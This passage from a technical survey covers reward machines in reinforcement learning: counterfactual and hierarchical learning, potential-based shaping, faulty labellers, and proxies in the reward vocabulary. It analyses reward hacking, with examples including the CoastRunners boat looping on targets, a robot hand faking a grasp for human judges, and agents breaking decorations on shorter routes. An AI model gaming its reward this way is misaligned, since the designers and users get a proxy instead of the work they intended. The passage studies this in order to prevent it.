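Qᵤ(s, a) ← Qᵤ(s, a) + α (r + γ maxₐ′ Qᵤ′(s′, a′) − Qᵤ(s, a))

Here r and u′ are the reward and next state that the machine would give from u. With tables, QRM and CRM are the same algorithm, because CRM's single table is the QRM tables combined. When neural networks replace the tables, QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM adds the counterfactual experiences to its stored data and uses one network that takes the machine state as an input. Neither keeps the convergence guarantee with neural networks.

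The 2018 version also learns several tasks at once. It keeps 13 tables when given machines for coffee delivery, patrolling, and delivering both coffee and mail. If an agent wanders into the office while patrolling, it also improves its policies for both delivery tasks.

CRM takes more computation than the baseline because it makes one update per machine state at each step, rather than a single update. The 1,024-state machine for collecting ten things therefore needs 1,024 updates per step. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest running the updates in parallel or making only a random subset of them.

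CRM also helps little if the agent cannot achieve one stage of the task while working on another. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot runs past five markers in a line and earns its main reward at the last. It has to pass the other four first, so the machine is already in the right state when it arrives, and the counterfactual updates don't bring the reward any earlier.

### A sub-policy for each transition: HRM

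Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) splits the task at the machine's state changes. For each pair of connected machine states ⟨u, w⟩, the agent learns an option, which is a policy for moving the machine from u to w. An option can start whenever the machine is in u and ends when the machine leaves u or the episode ends. A high-level policy chooses the next option.

The task of delivering coffee and mail in either order has five options that change the machine state: coffee first, mail first, coffee after mail, mail after coffee, and the final trip to the office. The definition also includes an option for staying in each of the four machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues left these out of their experiments, along with options that lead to failure. The high-level policy takes the agent's position as input, so the agent can learn to fetch the closer item first.

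While training an option, HRM adds a bonus r⁺ to the machine's reward when the machine moves to w, and a penalty r⁻ when it moves to some other state instead. In the grid-world experiments, r⁺ was 1 and r⁻ was 0. Every real step updates all the options, as in CRM. The high-level table has its own update. If an option started in ⟨s, u⟩, ran for k steps, collected a discounted reward R and ended in ⟨s′, u′⟩, then

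Q(s, u, w) ← Q(s, u, w) + α (R + γᵏ max_w′ Q(s′, u′, w′) − Q(s, u, w))

If the step ends the episode, the target is R alone. The bonuses make reward less sparse for the options, because the agent is rewarded for reaching the coffee without having to complete a delivery.

However, the reward used to train an option doesn't include anything that happens after the option ends. Suppose one coffee station is 2 steps away and the office is 12 steps beyond it, while another station is 4 steps away and the office is 4 steps beyond that. An option trained to reach coffee as quickly as possible will learn to go to the nearer station, so the whole trip takes 14 steps instead of 8.

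| Coffee station | Value to the coffee option, from r⁺ = 1 | Value of the whole delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearer | 0.9¹ = 0.9 | 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.254 |
| Farther | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478 |

The coffee option learns to go to the nearer station, even though this makes the delivery worth about half as much. More training does not help, because the high-level policy can choose "get coffee" but not which station to use. The office map in the reward-machine papers has two coffee stations and produces this mistake. A designer who knew of the problem could give each station its own proposition and next machine state, which would create two coffee options but enlarge the machine.

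Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018) describe this as a general weakness of hierarchical methods, which restrict the available policies and can exclude the best one. HRM does not exclude the best policy when the quickest way to finish each stage also leaves the agent in the best position to start the next, as it would with a single coffee station.

### Automated reward shaping

The fourth method gives the agent guiding rewards based on a potential for each machine state. Camacho and colleagues introduced it in 2019. The designer does not have to choose the potentials, because a short calculation on the machine alone provides them. The calculation, called value iteration, treats the machine as a small environment in which the agent can pick any label it likes at each step. Starting from v = 0 everywhere, it repeats

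v(u) ← max_σ (δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)))

for every non-terminal machine state until nothing changes, where σ ranges over all labels. It works only for simple machines, because it has no information about environment states or actions.

For coffee delivery with γ = 0.9, the best label in u₁ is {*office*}, which earns a reward of 1 immediately, so v(u₁) = 1. The best label in u₀ is {*coffee*}, so v(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Terminal states keep the value 0. Toro Icarte and colleagues set the potential to the negative of this value, so Φ(u₀) = −0.9, Φ(u₁) = −1, and Φ = 0 for "delivered" and "failed". The extra reward for each transition is γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

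| Transition | Task reward | Extra reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u₀ to u₀: nothing happens | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 |
| u₀ to u₁: gets coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 |
| u₀ to failed: breaks a decoration | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| u₁ to u₁: nothing happens | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 |
| u₁ to failed: breaks a decoration | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| u₁ to delivered | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

This looks like a mistake. The agent earns a little for doing nothing and a lot for breaking a decoration, but no extra reward for getting the coffee. The optimal policy nevertheless stays the same, because the extra rewards always add up to the same total. Over an episode of N steps, their discounted sum is

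Σ γᵗ (γΦ(uₜ₊₁) − Φ(uₜ)) = γᴺΦ(u_N) − Φ(u₀), with t running from 0 to N − 1.

Each potential between the first and the last is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the same discount, so the two terms cancel (a telescoping sum). Since Φ(u_N) is 0 in a terminal state, the total is −Φ(u₀) = 0.9, whatever the agent does.

| Episode | Extra rewards, in order | Their discounted sum | Task return |
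| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four-move delivery | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Breaks a decoration at once | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Breaks a decoration on the third step | 0.09, 0.09, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wanders forever without coffee | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, … | 0.9 | 0 |

The delivery therefore beats each alternative by 0.729, as it did without shaping. The higher rate for waiting with coffee, 0.1 instead of 0.09, gives the agent no incentive to collect it in the long run, although Toro Icarte and colleagues describe it as one. The agent gives up 0.09 on the step where it takes the coffee, which exactly offsets the higher rate afterwards.

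Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any guiding reward for transitions that is not a difference of potentials may make a suboptimal policy look best. Klassen's slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the standard example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

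Klassen's slides also show that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ. The ranking of actions therefore doesn't change, and nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

### Why the ending matters, and what shaping changes

The cancellation depends on the last potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

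Lowering the potential of "failed" could stop the agent from earning a bonus when it breaks a decoration, but it could also change which of two risky routes is best. With Φ(failed) = −1, for example, each breakage would reduce the agent's reward by a further 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore leave all terminal potentials at 0.

Grześ adds that the potential must be 0 wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. If training ends an episode after ten steps without setting the potential to 0, the leftover term is 0.9¹⁰ × (−1) ≈ −0.349 if the agent has coffee and 0.9¹⁰ × (−0.9) ≈ −0.314 if it doesn't. An agent with no time left to deliver would then get a slightly higher shaped return by not picking up the coffee.

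Even when the endings are correct, the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. The potentials depend only on the machine state, so every move that leaves the machine in u₀ earns the same 0.09, whether it leads towards the coffee or away from it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classes potentials over machine states as ordinary fixed shaping on an enlarged state space. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a tabular Q-learning agent with such shaping behaves exactly as it would without shaping if each entry had started higher by Φ. This holds for agents that choose actions by comparing entries, as the one described above does.

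In the grid-world experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, all entries started at 2, so shaping in the coffee task is equivalent to starting at 1.1 in u₀ and 1 in u₁. No policy can earn more than 1, so the agent has smaller overestimates to correct. If the entries had started at 0, the same shaping would have been equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1. Whichever action the agent tried first would then have looked better than the rest, and the agent would have tended to repeat it. Klassen's slides suggest a potential close to the true value of each state, without the minus sign. In the coffee task, this would turn the bonus for breaking a decoration into a penalty of the same size, without changing the optimal policy.

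### False labels in the training reward

When the machine computes the training reward from a faulty labeller's output, Q-learning can work perfectly and still learn the wrong thing. Suppose the labeller wrongly reports *office* one time in ten when the agent is at a particular square next to a wall. An agent with coffee can stay there by walking into the wall, and each attempt has a 10% chance of earning the reward of 1. The value of waiting is

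0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.526,

while a real delivery n steps away is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. From eight steps away or more, waiting for the false report is the better policy.

More experience does not correct the effect of false labels. As long as the chance of a labelling error depends only on the current step, the product process with false labels is still a Markov decision process, so Q-learning converges to the optimum for those labels rather than for the intended goal.

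CRM uses the same label for every machine state, so one labelling error can corrupt more value estimates than in ordinary Q-learning. Suppose the agent has no coffee when the labeller falsely reports *office*. Ordinary Q-learning is unaffected, because the machine ignores *office* in u₀. CRM also updates the entry for u₁, where *office* means a completed delivery, and with α = 0.5 that entry rises from 0 to 0.5. The agent has then learned a wrong place to deliver coffee.

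CRM uses a false label in every update it makes at that step, but the label does harm only where it changes the transition or the reward. In the machine for collecting ten things, any given item is still uncollected in half of the 1,024 states. If the labeller misses that item once, CRM makes 512 wrong updates at that step, while ordinary Q-learning makes at most one.

If the real reward comes from the same faulty labels, CRM with enough experience is no more biased than ordinary Q-learning, because both learn from the same mixture of correct and false labels for each machine state and converge to the same wrong optimum. The two methods differ more when a human supervisor provides the correct reward. The supervisor judges only what really happened, so CRM must compute the rewards for all the other machine states from the label.

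In HRM, if the labeller reports *coffee* on an empty square, the coffee option receives its bonus there, even if a supervisor later withholds the reward for the delivery. The bonus is not a difference of potentials, so later rewards do not cancel it. If that square is closer than the real coffee and the labeller reliably reports *coffee* there, the option learns to go to the empty square.

### False labels in shaping alone

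A designer can also use the faulty labels only for shaping. A supervisor might judge whether the delivery succeeded, while the agent keeps a correct record of its progress and an error-prone classifier only triggers the shaping rewards. If this classifier misses the coffee on the four-move walk, the potential stays at −0.9 until the episode ends, and the shaping rewards are 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.9 instead of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Every shaping reward is wrong, but their discounted sum is still 0.9, so the value of the route is unchanged.

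For this to work, the potential must be 0 when the real episode ends, whatever the classifier has reported. Each step must also start from the potential that the previous step ended with. If someone corrects the recorded state from u₁ to u₀ between two steps without accounting for the change, a difference of 0.1 stays in the sum.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved the corresponding result for potentials that change during learning in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The extra reward becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states, and the sum telescopes as before. They tested it in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. One agent received a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time it entered a state. Another received a random potential between 0 and its current distance from the goal, which tended to draw it away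 from the goal. They ran each agent for 1,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 100 times. Both agents learned more slowly than an agent without shaping, but still learned the 41-step route.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential function throughout training. The paper notes that the guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the potential function is, as long as terminal potentials are zero.

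The maze closely parallels false labels, with one difference. Devlin and Kudenko drew a new potential each time, but a record that misses the coffee can stay wrong for the rest of the trip. The potentials still cancel when summed over the episode. But Q-learning updates its table one step at a time, and if the table does not include the faulty record, the same product state can receive different guidance depending on an earlier error. Bahrpeyma therefore limits the guarantee to a state space that contains everything the potential depends on. Here the agent would need to condition on both the correct record and the faulty one or, when Parac and colleagues compute potentials from beliefs, on the belief.

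## Theory: labels that leave out or misstate the goal

A labeller can report every proposition correctly and still give the agent the wrong goal. Even a perfect coffee detector can't prevent this if the goal also depends on something that no proposition describes, or if the labelling function defines *coffee* differently than the designer intended. These failures come from the choice of propositions, so better sensors or more training won't fix them.

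### When a vocabulary is adequate

If two histories produce the same label trace, a simple reward machine gives them the same rewards. It starts in u₀ both times, and each label moves it to the same next state and produces the same reward. If the designer wants to reward only one of the histories, no simple machine over those labels can do it, however many states it has.

A machine that outputs functions r(s, a, s′) can express slightly more. It can penalize the agent for stepping onto a particular square even if no proposition names that square, but it cannot withhold a later reward because of that step. Only labels change the machine state, so nothing records the step. Parac and colleagues therefore require that the label trace and the current environment state together determine the reward. Even when they do, a finite machine may not exist, as in the task of returning exactly as many cups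 as the agent took.

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent on a small grid must bring coffee to the office without touching an obstacle.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | start | coffee | | | |
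| Row 2 | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

Suppose the sensor always reports an obstacle on the empty square in row 1, column 4. One agent collects the coffee, walks right to column 4 and steps down into the office, which deserves a reward of 1. Another collects the coffee, walks right to column 3, steps down onto a real obstacle and then right into the office, which deserves 0. Both produce the trace { }, {*coffee*}, { }, {*obstacle*}, {*office*}, so no simple machine can reward them correctly. (Verginis and colleagues use a second walk that crosses both obstacles. Its third label is {*obstacle*} instead of { }, so a machine could tell that walk from the first.)

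The same paper shows that a wrong label can also be harmless. Suppose the square in row 1, column 4 holds water, the task is to bring either coffee or water, and the sensor reports the water as coffee. A machine that rewards *coffee* followed by *office* still gives the right reward for every walk. In general, a labeller can merge two labels and keep the rewards correct if, in every machine state, the correct machine makes the same transition and gives the same reward for both. A vocabulary that is adequate for this task may fail if the task changes to bringing only coffee.

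### Leaving out the decoration

Suppose the designer of the coffee task forgets the proposition *decoration*. The shortest route that appears to succeed takes 8 steps and crosses a decoration between the coffee and the office. Going around the decoration takes 12 steps. The values below use γ = 0.9.

| Route | Intended value | Value without *decoration* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 steps, through the decoration | 0 | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478 |
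| 12 steps, around it | 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314 | 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314 |

The label on the decoration's square is now { }, so the machine stays in u₁ and the optimal agent breaks the decoration every time. A high discount factor does not prevent this. With γ = 0.999, the shorter route through the decoration is still worth more than the longer route around it (0.993 versus 0.989).

Although the two traces have different lengths, a designer can't fix the machine by withholding reward for deliveries that take fewer than 12 steps. An agent can collect the coffee, walk into a wall four times and then cross the decoration, which produces the same trace as the 12-step detour.

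Restoring *decoration* and its transition to "failed" fixes the problem. A penalty would also work. If the breakage happens on the fifth step and the episode continues, any penalty above about 0.25 makes the detour better. Either fix is easy for one kind of object. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses a robot that knocks over a vase in its way, and points out that a designer can penalise this but may not be able to list everything else the robot could damage, such as walls and electrical sockets.

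Amodei and colleagues consider penalising change to the environment in general. A reward machine could express this as a single proposition, *unnecessary change*, instead of a long list of propositions, but someone would still have to define it. They warn that a simple penalty on distance from the initial state would make the robot resist changes that people make, and that whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as always changing depends on how the designer represents the environment.

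### When *coffee* only means being at the coffee station

On the office grid, the label *coffee* marks the coffee station, and the agent has coffee as soon as it steps there. A real robot also needs a cup, but if the designer keeps the same label, a robot that arrives without a cup still triggers it.

Suppose the trip takes 8 steps without a cup and 11 steps if the robot first collects one from a shelf. The discounted reward is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478 for the first trip and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 for the second, so the best policy skips the shelf and delivers no coffee. The label is a proxy, something easy to detect that usually accompanies what the designer wants. A proxy is harmless here if triggering it without coffee never saves any steps, for example if the robot has a cup permanently attached.

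People can supply such a label. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results from machine learning, describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand from a single camera angle and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

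One repair for the coffee task is to redefine *coffee* to be true only when the robot is holding a full cup, which might require a scale or a camera. Another is to add a proposition *cup*. If *cup* is true at every step while the robot is holding a cup, the transition from u₀ to u₁ can require both *coffee* and *cup*, and the machine needs no extra state. If *cup* is true only at the moment the robot picks up a cup, the machine needs a third non-terminal state, and the number of product states on the 108-square grid rises from 216 to 324. Either repair may only produce a better proxy for the goal, since a label based on a scale, for example, would also be true for a full cup of water.

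### When the coffee has spilled

A label can also be correct when it is assigned but later become out of date. The reward machine for the coffee task moves to u₁ when the agent collects coffee, and no transition leads back to u₀. If the coffee spills and no event marks the spill, the machine stays in u₁ and the agent still earns a reward of 1 at the office.

This can make a risky route look best. Suppose the agent can leave the coffee station by a rough 4-step path, on which it spills the coffee half the time, or by a smooth 6-step path.

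| Path to the office | Value according to the machine | Intended value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rough, 4 steps | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.5 × 0.729 ≈ 0.365 |
| Smooth, 6 steps | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 | 0.590 |

The designer can add an event *spill* that sends the machine from u₁ back to u₀. The agent may then return for more coffee. If the spill happens on the second step and going back takes two more steps, the rough path is worth at most 0.558, so the smooth path is best.

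A designer could instead replace both events with a status, *carrying coffee*, which the labeller reports at every step. The machine then needs only one non-terminal state and gives its reward when *carrying coffee* and *office* are both true. The status stays up to date as long as the labeller keeps checking it, but this requires a sensor that works throughout the trip. The agent must also be able to observe whether its cup is full, because the machine's state no longer records it.

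The harm depends on how the labels are used. If a human supervisor judges each delivery, the training reward is correct even though the machine state is not. The agent then learns that the rough path earns a reward only half the time, and takes the smooth one. But if it still spills the coffee, the machine state remains u₁, so the agent can't tell that the cup is empty and carries it to the office. A supervisor who withholds the reward after a breakage makes up for a missing *decoration* label more fully, because the agent can see which square it is about to enter. Faulty labels that only trigger potential-based shaping leave the best policy unchanged.

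### What a larger vocabulary costs

With n propositions there are 2ⁿ possible labels. The coffee task's three propositions give 8, and adding *cup* and *spill* gives 32. Twenty propositions give more than a million. A designer doesn't have to write a line for each label, because a condition such as "*coffee* and not *decoration*" covers many at once, but must still decide what unusual combinations mean. For example, a label containing both *coffee* and *spill* could mean that the agent spilled its old coffee and collected more, or that it spilled what it had just collected. Each proposition also needs a labeller, which can make mistakes.

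This is a good reason to keep vocabularies small, and some tools are designed to do so. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes a method for turning English task descriptions into reward machines. The method prompts a model to propose only events and conditions that the tasks refer to directly, and to leave out preconditions. For the task "bring coffee to the office", these rules exclude *cup*, which is a precondition, and *decoration*, which the sentence does not mention.

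Other researchers have the robot ask people about what is missing. In the user studies of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot's initial reward underspecified how it should behave near a laptop or a person, and participants corrected it by giving demonstrations or comparing trajectories. The researchers had chosen the gap themselves, so they knew what the robot should ask about, unlike a designer who has forgotten the decorations.

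### Optimising an imperfect reward

In each of the three coffee examples, the policy that earns the most from the machine is worse by the designer's standard than another available policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this can happen. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. They call the two rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

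J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. The missing decoration makes the rewards hackable, because the 8-step route ranks higher under the machine's rewards but the designer prefers the 12-step route.

Leaving something out does not always make a reward hackable. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A reward for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. In this example, omissions are safe if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room that the reward includes.

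Such safe cases disappear once the agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities it likes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two unhackable rewards must rank every policy in the same order, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a),

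where the sum runs over all states and actions, and F^π(s, a) is the discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. Each reward therefore has a fixed direction in the space of visit counts along which return rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. In a set that contains all the small variations on some policy, the agent can make that change.

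The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning all policies within any fixed distance ε > 0 of the best. In the coffee task, for example, suppose the agent reaches the fork between the two routes and takes the detour with probability p.

| Probability of the detour, p | Value according to the machine | Intended value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.396 | 0.157 |
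| 0.1 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| 0 | 0.478 | 0 |

Every improvement by the machine's standard makes the policy worse by the designer's, right up to the optimum.

The theorem covers finite Markov decision processes with Markovian rewards, and Skalse and colleagues do not apply it to reward machines. It can be extended to them through the product state ⟨s, u⟩. If breaking a decoration incurs a fixed penalty each time and the episode continues, the intended reward and the reward without *decoration* are both Markovian over the same finite set of product states. The theorem then applies directly, provided that terminal states count as states in which the agent stays forever with a reward of 0 and unreachable pairs are left out. The two rewards rank some policies differently and neither is constant, so they are hackable.

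The extension is weaker when the intended goal needs memory that the designer's machine lacks, as with the unreported spill. Both rewards are then Markovian only over triples ⟨s, u, w⟩, where w is the state of a correct machine. The theorem holds for policies that can depend on all three parts, but the agent sees only s and u. Its policies are a small subset of the full set and may not include all the small variations that the proof requires, so each case must be checked separately. For the spill, the rough and smooth paths are enough to show that the rewards are hackable.

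The result is more favourable if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies, at least two of which have different visit counts, there is a second reward that is unhackable with respect to the first and neither constant nor equivalent to it. The deterministic policies over the 216 product states form a finite set, with 4²¹⁶ members, or about 10¹³⁰. The designer's own machine is not one of these safe rewards, because both routes past the decoration are deterministic and so belong to the set.

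Optimising a hackable reward could lower the true reward, but will not necessarily do so. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements about policies that training is unlikely to find. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards for several environments and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Skalse and colleagues advise using such rewards to learn a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

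### Collecting the same reward again

Designers often add rewards for progress because the true reward is too sparse to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues say that experts typically do this by ad hoc trial and error. One common result is an agent that repeats a rewarded step without getting closer to the goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. Researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which the player earns points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

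A reward machine with one non-terminal state reproduces this. On *target*, it stays in u₀ and gives a reward of 1. On *finish*, it moves to "done" and gives a reward of 10. Suppose the agent can hit a target every 4 steps in the lagoon, while the course takes 40 steps and has a target every 5 steps until the finish. With γ = 0.9, circling forever has a discounted return of 0.9³/(1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 2.12, while finishing the race has a return of about 1.73. The self-loop on *target* causes this because the machine doesn't record which targets the agent has already hit. A chain of states, with one transition for each target in order, would reward each target only once, but it would need a separate proposition for every target.

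A loop can also run through several states, and fixing another fault can create one. Suppose the designer has added *spill* to the coffee machine, so that u₁ leads back to u₀, and also gives a reward of 0.2 whenever the agent collects coffee. If the agent can spill its coffee by stepping off the station and collect more by stepping back on, it receives 0.2 every two steps. Counted from the first coffee, the discounted return from this loop is 0.2/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.05. Delivering the coffee three steps later returns only 0.2 + 0.9³ ≈ 0.93, so the agent never goes to the office.

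Dharna and colleagues report a similar loop in the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had regenerating shields. The agents learned to let the shields regenerate and then damage them again instead of destroying the units.

Potential-based shaping avoids the coffee loop because going from u₀ to u₁ and back earns the same extra reward as waiting in u₀ for two steps.

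### Does a readable machine make mistakes easier to catch?

Parac and colleagues describe the structure of a reward machine as interpretable, and a careful reader could find both loops above by following the transitions around each cycle and adding up the rewards. But the machine for patrolling A, B, C and D also has a cycle with a positive total, and repeating that cycle is the goal. The self-loop on *target* would be harmless if the targets did not reappear, and the machine does not show whether they do. Dharna and colleagues conclude from CoastRunners that one has to examine the environment along with the reward function.

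The coffee failures differ in how easily a reader can find them by inspecting the machine. A reader may notice that no transition leaves u₁ when the coffee is lost. A reader who thinks of decorations can see that the list of propositions doesn't include them. But a reader can't tell from the machine whether *coffee* means a full cup or merely standing at the coffee station, because the transition table is the same in both cases.

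Even the readable part is harder to check than researchers have assumed. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people to check signal temporal logic specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants saw each specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree, and had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. On average, they were right 45% of the time. For half of the specifications, the correct answer was that every such plan would win, so always giving that answer would have scored about 50%.

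Participants also tended to err in the dangerous direction, by accepting specifications they should have rejected. When a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. The English version was the most popular but did not produce significantly better answers. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also searched for papers that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable and found 25, none of which had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

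None of the three formats was an automaton, and the participants were new to the task, so a designer reading a small reward machine could well do better. But Siu and colleagues explained the rules of the game and what the symbols meant, whereas a designer whose *coffee* label is a proxy starts with a wrong idea of what the symbol means.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) found confusion about the symbols as well. Participants used a simple logical language to describe a driving agent's behaviour, and most of their errors had two causes. Some participants confused "behind" with "in front of", for example by mixing up which car was behind the other. Others did not understand the constraints on what happened between the start and the end, and mostly ignored them. "Without breaking a decoration" is a constraint of this kind.

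Writing a specification may be harder than reading one. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic. According to Siu and colleagues, the participants tended to translate formulas into English well but showed many misconceptions when translating English into formulas.

Expert review and mathematical proof can also leave errors in a specification. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined specifications of formally verified software, whose developers had proved that the code matched its specification. They found ten errors in the specifications, with at least one in each of the six real-world systems they examined. They note that nobody can prove a specification itself correct, because there is no other formal statement of the intention to compare it with. They found the errors with software-testing methods, such as making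 small changes to a specification and checking the effect.

Examples seem to help more than formulas alone. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates example signals for a formula, so that the person writing it can see where it differs from what they meant. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found the tool useful in their own work. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user who can't write temporal logic only has to accept or reject examples. Accepting *pickup* followed by *deliver*, but rejecting both at the same step, eliminates every candidate formula that rejects the first trace or accepts the second. The same question would settle whether a single label containing both coffee and the office should count as a delivery.

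However, these examples are label traces, and a designer who sees *coffee* followed by *office* will accept the trace without knowing that the cup was missing. To catch a proxy or an omission, the designer has to see what happened in the environment. Based on the adequacy condition, the designer can search recordings of trained agents for two episodes with the same label trace, only one of which they would reward. One such pair proves that no simple machine over those labels can express the goal.

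## Theory: tracking progress when labels may be wrong

No label moves the coffee reward machine back from u₁ to u₀, so the risk of a false advance accumulates over time. If the labeller falsely reports *coffee* on 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false advance in n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 10% after 10 steps, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. To keep the risk below 5% over 100 steps, the labeller could make this mistake only about once in 2,000 steps. The risk from missed events grows more slowly, because the labeller can miss the coffee only on a step when the agent collects it.

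*RM-VLM* measures how often the recorded machine state goes wrong in two tasks on an 8-by-8 grid with coloured circles and triangles. The researchers flipped each proposition in each label with a fixed probability and then updated the machine state as if the labels were correct. The table shows the share of episodes in which the recorded state went wrong.

| Chance of flipping each proposition | Visit all six objects in a set order of colours | Visit red, blue, green and avoid triangles |
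| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 15% | 11% |
| 2% | 46% | 37% |
| 5% | 75% | 64% |

A sensor with a low error rate can also be wrong much of the time when it reports something rare. In an example from Parac and colleagues, a coffee sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and stays silent 99% of the time when it is not. Two of the 108 squares have coffee. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, Bayes' rule gives

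P(*coffee* | report) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

There is only one office, so an equally good office sensor gives 0.48, and more than half of its reports are false.

### What hiding the labels changes

In the framework of Li and colleagues, the true labels determine the training reward, but the agent sees a labeller's output instead of those labels. At each step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, which may show only part of the environment state. Its history is hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The labeller M maps this history to an output, such as a label or a probability for each possible label. The agent may use both the history and the labeller's outputs, and it aims to maximise expected return under the true labels. Li and colleagues prove three theorems about this problem.

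First, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for an agent that cannot see the full state. The hidden state is the product state ⟨s, u⟩, which changes by the same rule as with correct labels. The only difference is that the agent sees oₜ instead of the pair.

The second theorem is that the choice of labeller does not change the optimal behaviour. The labeller's output is a function of the history, which the agent already has, so an agent with enough memory could compute that output itself. The agent may still find the best policy far sooner with a good labeller than with a useless one. The theorem does not cover swapping one physical sensor for another if the sensors detect something missing from the agent's observations, because their readings then count as observations and changing them changes the problem.

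According to the third theorem, hiding the true labels does not lower the best achievable expected return if the agent observes the whole environment state. The labelling function depends only on s, a and s′, all of which the agent has seen, so its history determines the true labels. Under partial observation, hiding the labels can lower the best achievable return. The proof uses an environment with two equally likely states. The agent stays in one of them for the whole episode, and both states produce the same observation. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the state, and one proposition is true only in the first state. Without the label, the agent can only guess, and its average reward is 0.5 per step. With the label, it knows the state after one step. In an endless episode with γ = 0.9, the expected return is 9.5 with the label and 5 without it.

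The gold mine is fully observed in this sense, because the robot sees its own square and the layout never changes. With enough training, the robot could learn which squares hold gold from the true rewards alone. The labeller's guesses can make that training much shorter, or mislead the robot while it learns.

### Inferring the machine state

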